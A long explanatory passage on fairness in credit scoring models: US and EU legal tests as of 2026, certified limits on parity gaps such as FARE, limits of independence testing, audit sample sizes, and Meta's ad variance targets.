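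### Judging outcomes and searching for alternatives

Disparate impact requires a different kind of evidence. The American credit rules set out the usual test until July 2026, and NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an article from the National Consumer Law Center, reproduces the old text. It raises three questions for a lender:

1. Does the practice have a disproportionately negative effect on a protected group?
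2. Does it meet a legitimate business need?
3. Could the lender reasonably meet that need as well "by means that are less disparate in their impact"?

Deleting the group column answers none of these questions. It may reduce the effect on group B, but the lender has to measure the effect to find out. Sapiezynski and colleagues describe a 2019 proposal by the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) that would have changed this for housing. It offered a defence to companies that could show that their model was predictive and that its inputs were not close proxies for protected attributes. The Facebook results show the weakness of such a defence, since a tool can remain almost as skewed after its demographic inputs are removed. HUD left the defence out of its final rule in 2020.

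The third question has led many lenders to search for less discriminatory models. This usually supplements the review of individual variables, such as the green, yellow and red lists that Sharma mentions. A typical search has four steps:

1. Train many models that use different features, settings or training methods.
2. Measure how well each one predicts repayment.
3. Compare the groups' approval rates under each model, using recorded or estimated group membership.
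4. Look for a model that predicts about as well as the current one but has a smaller disparity.

Suppose the lender tries four sets of features and sets each model's cut-off so that it approves half of all applicants. These figures are invented:

| Features | AUC for repayment | Approved, A / B | Group B's rate divided by group A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, credit history, postcode | 0.74 | 64% / 36% | 0.56 |
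| Income, credit history | 0.73 | 56% / 44% | 0.79 |
| Income, banded credit history | 0.70 | 53% / 47% | 0.89 |
| Income, credit history, rent payments | 0.74 | 54% / 46% | 0.85 |

The lender's removal procedure produces the third model, which has the smallest disparity but is the worst at predicting repayment. The fourth model predicts as well as the original and has a much smaller disparity. The lender could not have found it by only deleting features, because it replaces postcode with a new feature, a record of rent payments, which identifies reliable borrowers with short credit histories.

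The search only requires the lender to compare the results of particular models. The lender therefore also does not have to decide whether postcode is a fair feature in general, a question that Lechner and colleagues showed has no answer.

However, the lender cannot try every possible model, so a failed search does not prove that no better alternative exists. If the lender tries hundreds of models, the smallest measured gap may be small partly by luck, so the lender should measure that model's gap again on new applicants. The old legal test also does not specify how much accuracy a lender must give up for a smaller disparity. A lender could argue that even a small loss of accuracy means the alternative does not serve its needs "as well".

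In January 2025 the CFPB reported that its own examiners had run such searches, using open-source software to build alternatives to some lenders' credit scoring models. The alternatives appeared to reduce disparities while predicting about as well.

### Federal rules in December 2026

The CFPB has since removed the legal basis for requiring these searches under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Its April 2026 rule, summarised on its page *12 CFR Part 1002*, followed an April 2025 executive order that directed agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their regulations and enforcement.

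The rules still cover some proxies. The official commentary, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.6*, states that a neutral criterion is unlawful if it functions as a proxy "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected attribute. This wording was in force in early December 2026.

Under this standard, the lender's reason for using postcode matters more than the effect on group B. A lender that keeps postcode to exclude group B breaks the rule, but one that keeps it only because it predicts repayment probably does not, even if the lender knows that the model refuses far more people from group B. Feature removal gives some evidence of good intentions, but the rule no longer requires the lender to show that removal reduced the disparity.

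Because of the word "advantaging", a lender that chooses features specifically to approve more people from group B might now have to explain why this does not count as intending to advantage them. The April rule also bars lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. Lenders may therefore become more cautious about remedies that take group membership into account.

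The rules do not always require removal, even of protected attributes. A statistically sound credit scoring system may use an applicant's age directly, as long as it treats applicants aged 62 or over at least as favourably as younger ones. The commentary also refers to self-tests, for which lenders may collect some information about protected attributes that they could not use to judge an application.

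The legal position could change again. The National Fair Housing Alliance challenged the April rule in a federal court in Washington in May 2026, and the October lawsuit described by Rouzer is before a court in Massachusetts. Courts no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation of a statute, so a judge could decide that the Act does cover disparate impact. NCLC, whose lawyers represent the plaintiffs in the October case, argues that 50 years of consistent interpretation support that reading.

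Other agencies have made similar changes. The Transportation Department rescinded part of its disparate-impact regulations in June, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). The Education Department followed in July and will now treat a school policy that harms one group more than others as discrimination only if the harm is intentional, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

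HUD proposed in January to repeal its disparate-impact regulation. But the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act itself allows disparate-impact claims, and an agency cannot overturn that decision. A mortgage lender therefore still has to consider its model's outcomes.

### State and European rules

State law can also make a lender responsible for outcomes. NCLC notes that state courts need not follow the CFPB's reading when they interpret their own credit discrimination laws. It lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong protections. In September 2026, 14 state attorneys general said in guidance that they would continue to enforce civil rights protections, including in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

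Some states have written rules specifically about proxies or algorithms, though mostly for employment and insurance:

- **Illinois** amended its Human Rights Act with effect from January 2026. Employers may not use artificial intelligence in a way that has a discriminatory effect, and the law separately forbids them to use zip codes as a proxy for protected groups.
- **California** adopted employment regulations, in effect since October 2025, that define a proxy as a characteristic "closely correlated" with a protected one. Evidence that an employer tested its system for bias, or failed to, can count in a discrimination case.
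- **Colorado** passed a law in 2021 that forbids insurers to use outside consumer data, algorithms or predictive models in ways that unfairly discriminate. It directs the state's insurance commissioner to make rules on how insurers must assess that risk.

California's definition of a proxy covers a close correlation, the British test for direct discrimination requires exact correspondence, and the federal credit rules require intention. The lender's postcode column could therefore be a proxy under California's definition but not under the other two. A lender's claim to have removed "all proxies" is ambiguous unless the lender says which definition it used.

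New York City requires bias testing instead of restricting inputs. Lighthouse Reports notes that since July 2023, employers there have not been allowed to use AI to screen people unless the system has had a bias audit.

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets requirements for both data and testing. It classes as high-risk most systems that assess people's creditworthiness and systems that public authorities use to decide eligibility for welfare. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for systems like these.

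The Act does not require developers to delete protected attributes, and in exceptional cases it allows them to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias.

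## Proving a limit for every model trained on the cleaned data

A credit bureau that shares its cleaned data cannot test every model others will train on it, so it needs to prove in advance a limit on the parity gap that holds for all of them. The largest possible gap equals 2 × (best balanced accuracy) − 1, where the best balanced accuracy is the highest anyone can achieve when guessing people's group from their cleaned records. The bureau therefore has to prove an upper limit on that accuracy, which it cannot do by showing that some attempts at guessing failed.

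Jovanović and colleagues solve the problem by making the cleaned data so simple that the best guesser is easy to find. Their method, FARE ("Fairness with Restricted Encoders"), replaces each person's record with one of a limited number of cells, like the lender's three cells of credit history and income. If the groups are equal in size, the best guess for anyone in a cell is whichever group is more common there, so the limit can be found by counting the people from each group in each cell.

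### How FARE computes the limit

FARE splits the available records into a training set, a validation set and a test set.

1. **Build the cells.** A decision tree sorts the people in the training set with questions such as whether their income is above £30,000. Everyone in a cell then gets the same record, made up of typical values for that cell.
2. **Estimate the group sizes.** The training set also shows what share of the population belongs to each group.
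3. **Count the groups in each cell.** This step uses the validation set, which played no part in building the tree. A binomial confidence interval turns each count into an upper limit on the group's true share of the cell.
4. **Average over the cells.** The test set shows how common each cell is. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to fall from the true average, adds a margin for error.
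5. **Convert the result.** If the average, including the margin, is S, no model that sees only the cells has a parity gap above 2S − 1.

An ordinary decision tree chooses the questions that best separate repayers from defaulters. FARE's tree also favours questions that leave the groups evenly mixed. It measures mixing with Gini impurity, G = 2p(1 − p), where p is one group's share, and chooses the questions that minimise

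> (1 − γ) × G(outcome) + γ × (0.5 − G(group)).

The developer sets γ between 0 and 1, and a higher value gives more weight to mixing the groups.

For a 95% guarantee, Jovanović and colleagues allow a 0.5% chance of error for the group sizes, 4% for all the cells together and 0.5% for the average. These add up to 5%, so all the estimates hold at once with at least 95% probability.

The true limit for the lender's three cells is 0.1. Suppose each of the three sets has 10,000 records, and their shares happen to match the population's exactly.

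| Cell | Records | Share of the more common group | Upper limit on that share | Adjusted for group sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,500 | 55.6% | 57.4% | 0.591 |
| 2 | 3,000 | 50.0% | 52.3% | 0.538 |
| 3 | 2,500 | 60.0% | 62.4% | 0.642 |

The last column is slightly higher because the lender can be sure only that each group makes up at least 48.6% of the population, so it multiplies each limit by 0.5/0.486. The average over the cells, weighted by their size, is 0.588. Hoeffding's inequality adds

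> (0.642 − 0.538) × √(ln(1/0.005) / 20,000) ≈ 0.002.

S is therefore about 0.59, and the limit on the parity gap is about 0.18. The limit is 0.37 with 1,000 records in each set and 0.12 with 100,000.

The calculation assumes that the records are independent draws from the population, but it assumes nothing about how features are distributed or which models people will train. Linear erasure, by contrast, protects only against linear predictors.

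### What the limit is worth on real data

Jovanović and colleagues tested FARE on about 218,000 health records. The task was to predict an index of patients' other illnesses, and the protected attribute was being over 60. A neural network trained on the cells was right 79.3% of the time. Its measured parity gap was 26.2 percentage points, and the 95% limit for all models was 39.1 points.

They then trained 24 other classifiers on the same cells, including random forests, decision trees and larger neural networks. They trained half for accuracy and half to make the gap as large as possible. The gap stayed below the limit for all 24, but some of the classifiers trained for accuracy had a larger gap than the original network. A developer who had measured only that network would have underestimated how large the gap could be with other classifiers.

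A limit of 39.1 points is still a weak promise. It would allow a lender to approve 70% of one group and 31% of the other. The developer can lower it by using fewer cells, as another of their experiments shows:

| Maximum number of cells | Accuracy | Measured gap | 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78.6% | 0.029 | 0.067 |
| 5 | 80.0% | 0.057 | 0.105 |
| 8 | 80.0% | 0.057 | 0.113 |
| 20 | 80.3% | 0.045 | 0.144 |
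| 50 | 80.5% | 0.049 | 0.191 |

Increasing the number of cells from five to 50 hardly changed the measured gap but nearly doubled the limit. More cells describe people in more detail, which can help a malicious user. They also leave fewer people in each cell, which widens the confidence intervals. When the researchers put more weight on mixing the groups, 50 cells gave an accuracy of 77.7% and a limit of 0.082.

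Parity does not depend on outcomes, so one limit covers every prediction task on the same population, including tasks the developer never considered. But the limit can be much higher than a particular model's gap. On one of five further tasks with the health records, the measured gap was below 0.05 and the limit was 0.57. FARE can also give limits for equalised odds, but those limits were much looser for the more accurate versions.

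A regulator who receives such a limit should check how the lender obtained it. If the lender built 20 trees, computed a limit for each from the same held-out records and published the lowest, the chance that the published limit is wrong could be well above 5%. Each record must also describe a different person. Jovanović and colleagues showed that copying a data set many times lowers the computed limit, and they warn that the lower figure does not apply to the original population. The limit also fails if a bank combines the cells with other information, such as the applicant's postcode.

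### Later methods

Luo and colleagues' method lets users choose the limit in advance. It trains a model to transform the data, then trains an adversary to guess the group from the transformed data. It measures the adversary's parity gap on held-out records and uses a standard statistical test to compute an upper limit on the gap. If that upper limit is above the user's target, the method does not test a second candidate on the same records, because a developer who keeps testing will eventually pass by luck.

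Each method was run 20 times with different training data, and the goal was to stay within the target in at least 90% of runs. The newer method and FARE both did well, while most earlier methods often exceeded the target. FARE's limits were often several times higher than the targets, and the newer method usually gave more accurate predictions.

But the newer proof assumes that the adversary is the best possible guesser. In practice, the method uses a trained model as the adversary, and nobody can rule out a better one. FARE's cells remove this uncertainty. A developer who wants a fairer and more accurate model may prefer the newer method, but a sceptical regulator has more reason to trust FARE's looser limit.

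*Deep Fair Learning* (2025) instead limits a measure of statistical dependence between the learned features and the protected attribute. Under its assumptions, as the sample grows, this dependence approaches that of an ideal solution that balances accuracy against independence. The features in the ideal solution may still depend on the attribute, so a larger sample doesn't guarantee independence.

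### Why the records have to repeat

Suppose the lender releases detailed records instead of cells, with so many digits that no two applicants share a record. Imagine two possible worlds:

- In the **mixed world**, both groups have the same distribution of records. Nobody can guess the group, so the largest possible parity gap is 0.
- In the **sorted world**, each possible record belongs to only one group, which a coin toss decided before anyone applied. Someone who knew the results of the tosses could identify everyone's group, so the largest possible gap is 1.

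Samples from the two worlds look the same, because each record appears only once, with a group label that is effectively random. A valid 95% method must report a limit of 1 for at least 95% of samples from the sorted world, whatever the results of the tosses. Because the samples look the same, it must also report 1 for at least 95% of samples from the mixed world, where the true answer is 0. A larger sample does not help unless some records repeat.

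Cells avoid this problem because thousands of people share each one. If 2,500 of the 4,500 people in a cell belong to group A, the lender has good evidence that the groups are mixed there.

The alternative is to assume that similar records belong to each group in similar proportions. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar need in testing for conditional independence. With a continuous variable, a sample contains only one case for each value, so a test has to rely on nearby values behaving alike. The assumption is often reasonable, since an extra penny of income is unlikely to change anyone's chance of belonging to group B. But an outsider has to accept it before accepting the limit. Jovanović and colleagues found that earlier attempts at certificates needed assumptions of this kind, covered only certain models,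 or depended on quantities that nobody could compute.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about checklists of fairness criteria that compare the groups' averages, such as their approval rates under a particular model. If the groups' data differ at all, then even when every criterion on a finite checklist holds, some other criterion fails. Smola and Smola note an exception for limited families of criteria, which a finite checklist can cover. Cells provide such a family, because a lender that compares the groups' shares in all but one of the cells knows the parity gap of every possible model.

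### What tests of independence can show

A lender might instead test whether the cleaned records are statistically independent of group, but finding no dependence would not prove independence. Such a test detects dependence only if the data would be surprising under independence, so it can miss a real dependence when the sample is too small. Suppose a model approves 52.5% of group A and 47.5% of group B. A regulator who tests 200 applicants from each group at the usual 5% significance level would detect this gap only about 17% of the time.

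Some fairness claims are harder to test. A lender might say that its score depends on group only through income, meaning that score and group are unrelated among people with the same income. Statisticians call this conditional independence.

*The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2019) proves that no test of this claim is useful without further assumptions if the conditioning variable, here income, is continuous. A test that raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time for every conditionally independent distribution also detects any real dependence at most 5% of the time. The regulator would do just as well to ignore the data and raise an alarm at random 5% of the time.

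An example from He, Pogodin and colleagues shows why. Suppose we add the thirtieth decimal digit of a random number C to two other random numbers, A and B. C then explains the whole relationship between A and B, but only someone who knew to look at the thirtieth decimal would find this out. To anyone else, A and B appear strongly related and C appears irrelevant. A test that must avoid wrongly reporting, in such cases, that A and B are related beyond what C explains cannot reliably detect when they really are.

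This result does not apply to equalised odds with a yes-or-no outcome. Shah and Peters point out that when the conditioning variable has only a few values, a tester can run an ordinary independence test for each value. The regulator can test repayers and defaulters separately, although finding no dependence still does not prove independence. A lender that wants to condition on exact income or a detailed credit score does not have this option.

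He, Pogodin and colleagues looked for more ordinary reasons why these tests fail in practice. The tests they studied predict each of the two variables from the conditioning variable, then check whether the prediction errors are related. Poor predictions leave patterns in the errors that look like dependence and cause false alarms. They prove that a valid and useful test exists if the predictions are perfect. A practical test is therefore only as trustworthy as its model of how score and group depend on income.

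Most practical tests meet only a weaker requirement, that for each distribution the false alarm rate will eventually fall to 5% as the sample grows. The sample size needed can differ between distributions. Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, proves that even under this requirement, no test can eventually detect every kind of dependence. But the weaker requirement allows more than the stricter one, because one test that meets it does better than chance against all dependence and eventually detects any dependence above a chosen strength. A lender could use such a test to look for strong dependence, but not to show that there is no dependence.

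### New populations

FARE's limit applies to the population that supplied the held-out records. When Jovanović and colleagues built cells from Californian data for 2015 and tested them on data for 2016, the results were somewhat worse. A larger change in the population could make the limit meaningless.

Lechner and colleagues have a short proof that no useful cleaned data can guarantee parity on every population. It works for any decision rule that approves some people and refuses others:

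1. **Find one person in each group who gets a different decision from the other.** If everyone in group A gets the same decision, someone in group B must get the opposite one, because the rule does not treat everybody alike. If group A contains both approved and refused people, take anyone from group B and choose a person from group A with the opposite decision.
2. **Build a population from people like these two.** Half of it consists of people like the one from group A, and half of people like the one from group B. The rule approves everyone in one group and nobody in the other, so its parity gap is 1.

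For example, suppose the lender approves people with a credit history of five years or more. In a town where everyone in group A has a credit history that long and no one in group B does, the gap is 1.

Such towns are unrealistic, and the proof does not show how much a limit weakens under ordinary changes. The lender can calculate this if it assumes a maximum shift in each group's distribution over the cells. If neither distribution moves by more than 0.03 in total variation distance, the largest possible parity gap rises by at most 0.06, so a limit of 0.18 would become 0.24. The lender cannot justify the figure of 0.03 from the held-out records, so it needs other evidence, such as how far the distributions moved in earlier years.

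### New tasks

A guarantee of equalised odds for one prediction task may not hold for another, even if the population stays the same. Lechner and colleagues prove that if cleaned data allow perfect predictions on two different tasks, and the groups' success rates differ on at least one of them, the data cannot guarantee equalised odds for every model on both tasks.

Suppose 60% of group A and 40% of group B would repay a loan, and an insurer wants to predict from the same data who will make no claims. Since perfect predictions are possible on both tasks, a lender could approve exactly the people who will make no claims. To satisfy equalised odds, this rule must approve the same share of repayers in each group, say 80%, and the same share of defaulters, say 50%.

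| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repay and make no claims | 48% | 32% |
| Default and make no claims | 20% | 30% |
| Repayers among people who make no claims | 71% | 52% |

Now suppose the insurer accepts exactly the people who will repay a loan. Among people who will make no claims, it accepts 71% of group A and only 52% of group B, so it violates equalised odds. Choosing other percentages does not help unless the two tasks are identical or exact opposites. (The theorem as written overlooks opposites, such as predicting repayment and predicting default, but they matter little in practice.)

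A credit bureau therefore cannot promise equalised odds for every purpose without making some predictions less accurate. The theorem requires perfect accuracy on both tasks, so it does not rule out an approximate guarantee for a few named tasks, though the bureau would need outcome data for each.

### Guarantees that depend on a list

*From Ethical Declarations to Provable Independence* (Bhattacharya and Majumdar, 2025) proposes a method in which experts first list proxies formally in an ontology, a set of concepts and logical rules about them. One rule might be that anyone who attended a historically Black college belongs to the class "proxy for race". Software applies the rules to find everyone in each class. The method then changes the features as little as possible while making them independent of all the declared classes and their combinations.

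An advantage of this method over an informal search for proxies is that a regulator can read the rules and dispute them. The method also handles combinations of the declared classes, which checking one feature at a time would miss. Bhattacharya and Majumdar describe it as complete, but the software can infer only what follows from the rules. For example, rules about colleges and zip codes would not reveal that the verbs in a résumé are a proxy for gender.

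The list matters most when nobody has recorded the protected attribute. If the data include race and the experts declare it, making the features independent of race covers every proxy in that population, including those not on the list. Without race in the data, features made independent of the declared colleges and zip codes can still depend on race through surnames.

The proof also does not fit the proposed implementation. It requires a population that can be divided as finely as necessary, but the implementation uses a finite list of people. Suppose three applicants belong to a declared class and two do not. Each value of an altered feature must make up the same share of both groups. That share can be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 among the three, and 0, 1/2 or 1 among the two. The shares match only at 0 and 1, so all five applicants must get the same value. Assigning values partly at random would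 avoid this, but the planned algorithm does not use randomness that way.

Bhattacharya and Majumdar have not yet built the system or reported any experiments. Their planned certificate would include the result of an independence test, but such a test cannot prove independence.

### The price in accuracy

A low limit on the parity gap also limits how accurate a model can be. If the gap can be as large as T, Zhao and Gordon's argument about error rates gives

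> error rate in A + error rate in B ≥ difference in base rates − T.

where a group's base rate is its share of people with a good outcome. With repayment rates of 60% and 40%, FARE's limit of 0.18 in the worked example would reduce the minimum from 0.2 under exact parity to 0.02. A limit of 0.391 would impose no minimum at all. A weak guarantee may therefore cost little accuracy, though models trained on the cells can still make errors because the cells leave out useful details.

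A lender that wants equalised odds as well as parity faces a stricter bound. Smola and Smola measure how useful a decision rule is by the difference between the share of repayers and the share of defaulters it approves. In each group, they prove,

> usefulness ≤ (parity gap + equalised-odds gap) / difference in base rates,

where the equalised-odds gap is the larger of the differences in false positive and false negative rates. If both gaps are zero and the base rates differ, usefulness must be zero, so the lender would approve defaulters as often as repayers.

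The lender's equal-approval model from earlier reaches this bound. Its parity gap is 0 and its equalised-odds gap is 1/6, so its usefulness can be at most (1/6)/0.2, or 0.83. In group A it approves 83% of repayers and no defaulters, and in group B it approves all repayers and 17% of defaulters.

Smola and Smola tested three established methods for learning fair features on data about incomes and reoffending, and most results fell well below the bound. They could reach the bound, up to a point, by drawing cut-offs at random from a separate set for each group. But a lender can do this only if it knows each applicant's group when it makes the decision, which fairness through unawareness forbids.

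These bounds apply to accuracy measured against the recorded outcomes. In the lender's example of label bias, the recorded repayment rates are 60% and 40%, but the true rates are 60% and 54%. The minimum under exact parity is therefore 0.06, rather than 0.2, when accuracy is measured against true repayment.

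## Testing the finished model

A lender that uses only one model can test it by running it on applicants whose group the lender knows and comparing the groups' approval rates. The lender doesn't need to consider how its developers built the model, and it doesn't need a limit that applies to every model anyone could train from its data.

### How many applicants the test needs

Suppose a regulator wants to measure the demographic parity gap to within a margin ε, with confidence 1 − δ. She draws n applicants at random from each group, leaving out anyone in the training data, and records the model's decision on each. By Hoeffding's inequality, the share approved in one group's sample differs from that group's true approval rate by t or more with a probability of at most

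> 2 exp(−2nt²).

The sample size follows in three steps:

1. The gap is a difference between two rates, so if each estimate is within ε/2 of the truth, the estimated gap is within ε. Setting t = ε/2 turns the expression into 2 exp(−nε²/2).
2. Either estimate could miss. Allowing each a probability of δ/2 keeps the total chance of error at or below δ.
3. Setting 2 exp(−nε²/2) equal to δ/2 and solving for n gives

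> n = (2/ε²) × ln(4/δ).

| Margin ε | Applicants needed from each group, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 877 |
| 5 points | 3,506 |
| 2 points | 21,911 |
| 1 point | 87,641 |

If the regulator measures a gap of 0.03 with 3,506 applicants per group, she can conclude that the true gap is at most 0.08. To confirm a promise that the gap is at most 0.05 from the same measured gap, she needs a margin of error of 0.02, which requires about 21,900 applicants per group.

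These numbers are conservative. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the difference between the two rates reduces 3,506 to 1,476, and the usual normal approximation reduces it to about 770. But the calculation that gives 3,506 also ensures that each group's approval rate is estimated to within 2.5 points, which the regulator needs if the law limits the ratio of the rates.

The number of applicants needed for the test does not depend on how complicated the model is, so it is the same for a regression with two features and a language model with billions of weights.

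### What the result covers

The result applies to one model, one measure and one population. If the lender retrains the model, the regulator has to test it again. To test for equalised odds instead of parity, she has to estimate four rates, and for a margin of five points she needs about 4,100 repayers and as many defaulters from each group. Only 40% of group B repay in the earlier example, so she would have to sample more than 10,000 group B applicants. She would still not know whether the applicants who were refused loans would have repaid them.

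Within those limits, the test detects discrimination that remains after features are removed. An approval rate reflects every connection between group membership and the decision, including those nobody has identified. The points system based on postcode and type of home approved 45% of group A and 5% of group B, although each feature passed screening on its own. With 877 applicants per group, a regulator would very probably measure a gap of between 30 and 50 percentage points, even if she had never thought of type of home as a proxy.

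The test would not identify which features caused the gap, so a lender that fails it may still need to search for proxies to decide what to change. A small gap can also hide discrimination that cancels out. For example, Datta and colleagues imagined a bank that made extra offers to people who would probably decline them.

### Combinations of attributes

A model can treat groups equally on each attribute, such as race or sex, and still discriminate against people with a particular combination of attributes. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which half the applicants are Black and half are white, and each half is evenly split between men and women. A model that approves only Black men and white women approves 50% of each race and 50% of each sex, but it refuses every Black woman.

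The regulator could address this by testing the combinations too. Two sexes, five racial groups and four age bands make 40 combinations. To estimate all 40 approval rates to within 2.5 points at 95% confidence, the regulator needs about 5,900 people in each, or 236,000 altogether. If a combination accounts for only one applicant in 200, the regulator would have to draw nearly 1.2 million applicants at random to find 5,900 of its members.

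With more attributes, the search itself becomes impractical. A subgroup can be defined by a yes, a no or either answer on each attribute, so 20 yes-or-no attributes produce about 3.5 billion subgroups. Kearns and colleagues reduce the need for data by weighting each disparity by the size of the subgroup. The drawback is that a subgroup with 1% of applicants and an approval rate 50 percentage points below average counts for only 0.005.

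They also prove that finding the worst-treated subgroup in a large family of subgroups is as hard as a learning problem that is computationally hard in the worst case, even for some simple families. Real data may be easier, and they had some success using ordinary learning algorithms as auditors. If such an auditor finds a badly treated subgroup, the regulator can confirm the disparity on new applicants. If it finds none, a better auditor might still find one.

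### When nobody recorded the group

The test requires knowing each applicant's group, which many organisations do not record. A common way to estimate race in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines the racial make-up of people who share the applicant's surname with that of the area where the applicant lives.

If 30% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group B, the odds that the applicant does are 0.3 to 0.7, or 0.43. Group B members are four times as likely as group A members to live in South, so an address there raises the odds to 1.71, a probability of 63%. An address in North lowers the probability to 10%. If the regulator assigns people to a group at a cut-off of 50%, the same applicant counts as group B when living in South and group A when living in North.

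Errors of this kind can make a gap look smaller or larger. If two groups are the same size, the estimate is right for 80% of each, and its errors are unrelated to the decisions, the measured gap is 0.6 times the true one, so a true gap of 0.10 would appear as 0.06. But if the regulator guesses group from postcode alone, and the lender approves everyone in North and refuses everyone in South, she will measure a gap of 1 when the true gap is 0.6. A larger sample doesn't correct either error.

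Better estimates of race help somewhat. Cheng and colleagues applied machine learning to the same names and addresses and identified race more accurately than BISG, mainly because their method did better on minority groups. But the estimates were still noisy, and adding the rest of the health records helped little. A regulator who can ask a random sample of applicants which group they belong to avoids this problem, provided that those who refuse to answer are not treated differently from those who answer.

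### Repeating the test

A model's bias can change direction when the model is used on new applicants, as happened with Amsterdam's welfare model, so the lender has to repeat the test. Each repetition is another chance of a wrong assurance. If sixteen quarterly tests at 95% confidence are independent, the chance of at least one error could be up to 56%. Keeping the chance of any error over the four years at 5% means dividing δ by 16, which raises the sample needed for a five-point margin from 3,506 to about 5,700 per group each quarter. The increase is modest because δ enters the formula only through a logarithm.

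### Proving that no pair of applicants gets different treatment

Testing a model on a sample can miss rare cases. Formal verification can rule them out for a narrower property, which is that changing the recorded protected attribute never changes a prediction. The user gives a range for each feature, such as 1 to 100 hours of work a week. A solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of logical constraints, then searches for two people who match on everything except the protected attribute but get different predictions.

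If the solver finds such a pair, the model fails. If it proves none exists, the property holds for every possible applicant within the ranges, including those no sample would contain. The solver may also run out of time before it does either. Zhang and Sun report on a census-income network, about 85% accurate, for which the solver had to check 16,000 regions of possible inputs. In 178 minutes it got through 21, finding violations in 15 and reaching no answer in the other six.

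Their own method, certified training by randomised response, tries to avoid this difficulty by starting from a network that is easy to check:

1. **Start with a fair network.** The developer gives the weights very small random values and runs the solver. For the census data, the solver proved the property across all 16,000 regions in 38 minutes.
2. **Randomise the protected attribute during training.** Each time the algorithm uses a record, it keeps the true attribute with a set probability and otherwise substitutes another value. With two groups, the probability of keeping it is e^γ / (e^γ + 1), so γ = 1.1 would keep it about 75% of the time.
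3. **Choose γ before training.** The aim is that updates which would teach the network to respond to the attribute cancel out on average.

In the table, "unchanged" is the share of people in the test data whose prediction stayed the same when the researchers changed the attribute.

| Data set and attribute | Unchanged, ordinary / randomised training | Accuracy, ordinary / randomised training |
|---|---|---|
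| Law school, gender | 25.6% / 100% | 84.4% / 84.4% |
| Health, gender | 64.1% / 100% | 80.7% / 80.7% |
| Census income, gender | 96.4% / 100% | 83.3% / 83.2% |
| COMPAS, race | 90.1% / 100% | 72.5% / 67.8% |

The method cost almost no accuracy except on COMPAS, and on the census data it added only 2% to the training time.

The proof is weaker than the word "certified" suggests. The central theorem shows that the updated network is *expected* to be fair because the unwanted updates cancel out on average, but they may not cancel exactly in a given training run. Zhang and Sun limit the probability of a large deviation, but it is not zero, and training involves many updates. The solver's proof covers only the starting network, and the evidence that the finished one is fair comes from test records. Running the solver on the finished network could establish whether it is fair, but the method is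 designed to avoid that slow step.

The property also offers limited protection, because a lender can satisfy it just by deleting the group column. A solver is more useful when the model keeps that column as an input, as in the masked models of Ghili and colleagues.

### Proofs about a model the outsider cannot see

A lender may refuse to show its model to a regulator, or may submit one model for testing and use another. Cryptography can address both problems. The lender first publishes a commitment, a short code computed from the model's weights that ties the lender to that model without revealing it. The lender can then provide a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a verifier confirm that a statement about the committed model is true without seeing the weights.

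The statement can be about the model's behaviour. *FairProof* (Yadav et al., 2024) attaches a certificate to an individual decision. The certificate gives a distance within which the applicant's other features could change, along with the protected attribute, without altering the decision. *OATH* (Franzese et al., 2024) covers group measures such as the parity gap, and checks that the answers customers receive come from the committed model.

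The statement can instead be about how the developer trained the model, for example that the training algorithm ran on a committed data set with no group or postcode column. Such a proof would stop the lender from lying about feature removal, but it would not show that removing the features prevented discrimination, since the procedure would still have all its weaknesses.

Proofs of behaviour have a similar weakness because they depend on the test data. If the lender chooses the test applicants or supplies their group labels, it can prove a small gap on an unrepresentative sample. The regulator needs to choose the sample herself or be able to check where it came from.

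### Meta's numerical targets

Meta has had to test outcomes on a very large scale. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), the company retired Special Ad Audiences and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System for housing ads. The system compares the people who see an ad with those who were eligible to see it.

The system measures what Meta calls variance, which is the total variation distance between two sets of shares. The first set is each group's share of the ad's impressions, or times it appeared on someone's screen. The second is each group's share of all ad impressions received by the eligible audience over the previous 30 days. If men received 40% of the ad's impressions but 50% of the eligible audience's, and women received the rest, the variance is (0.1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.1.

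Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, describe how the system corrects an imbalance. Whenever an ad could appear, Meta runs an auction that ranks the competing ads by

> advertiser's bid × estimated chance of a response + quality score.

The system raises or lowers the bid to move the ad's audience closer to the eligible one. It receives a summary of the viewer's characteristics and regular measurements of the ad's variance, but not the individual viewer's race or gender. Meta makes those measurements using gender from users' profiles and race estimated with BISG, so the system relies on group information that feature removal would discard.

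The targets specify what share of housing ads must have a variance below 10% and below 5%. The U.S. Department of Justice (2023) set out the rising targets in a letter to the court, and Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives later results from the outside reviewer. These figures are for ads with more than 1,000 impressions:

| Measure | Target, April 2023 | Target, December 2023 | Result, May–August 2024 |
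|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance of 10% or less | 82.6% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% or less | 73.2% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% or less | 72.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% or less | 54.3% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

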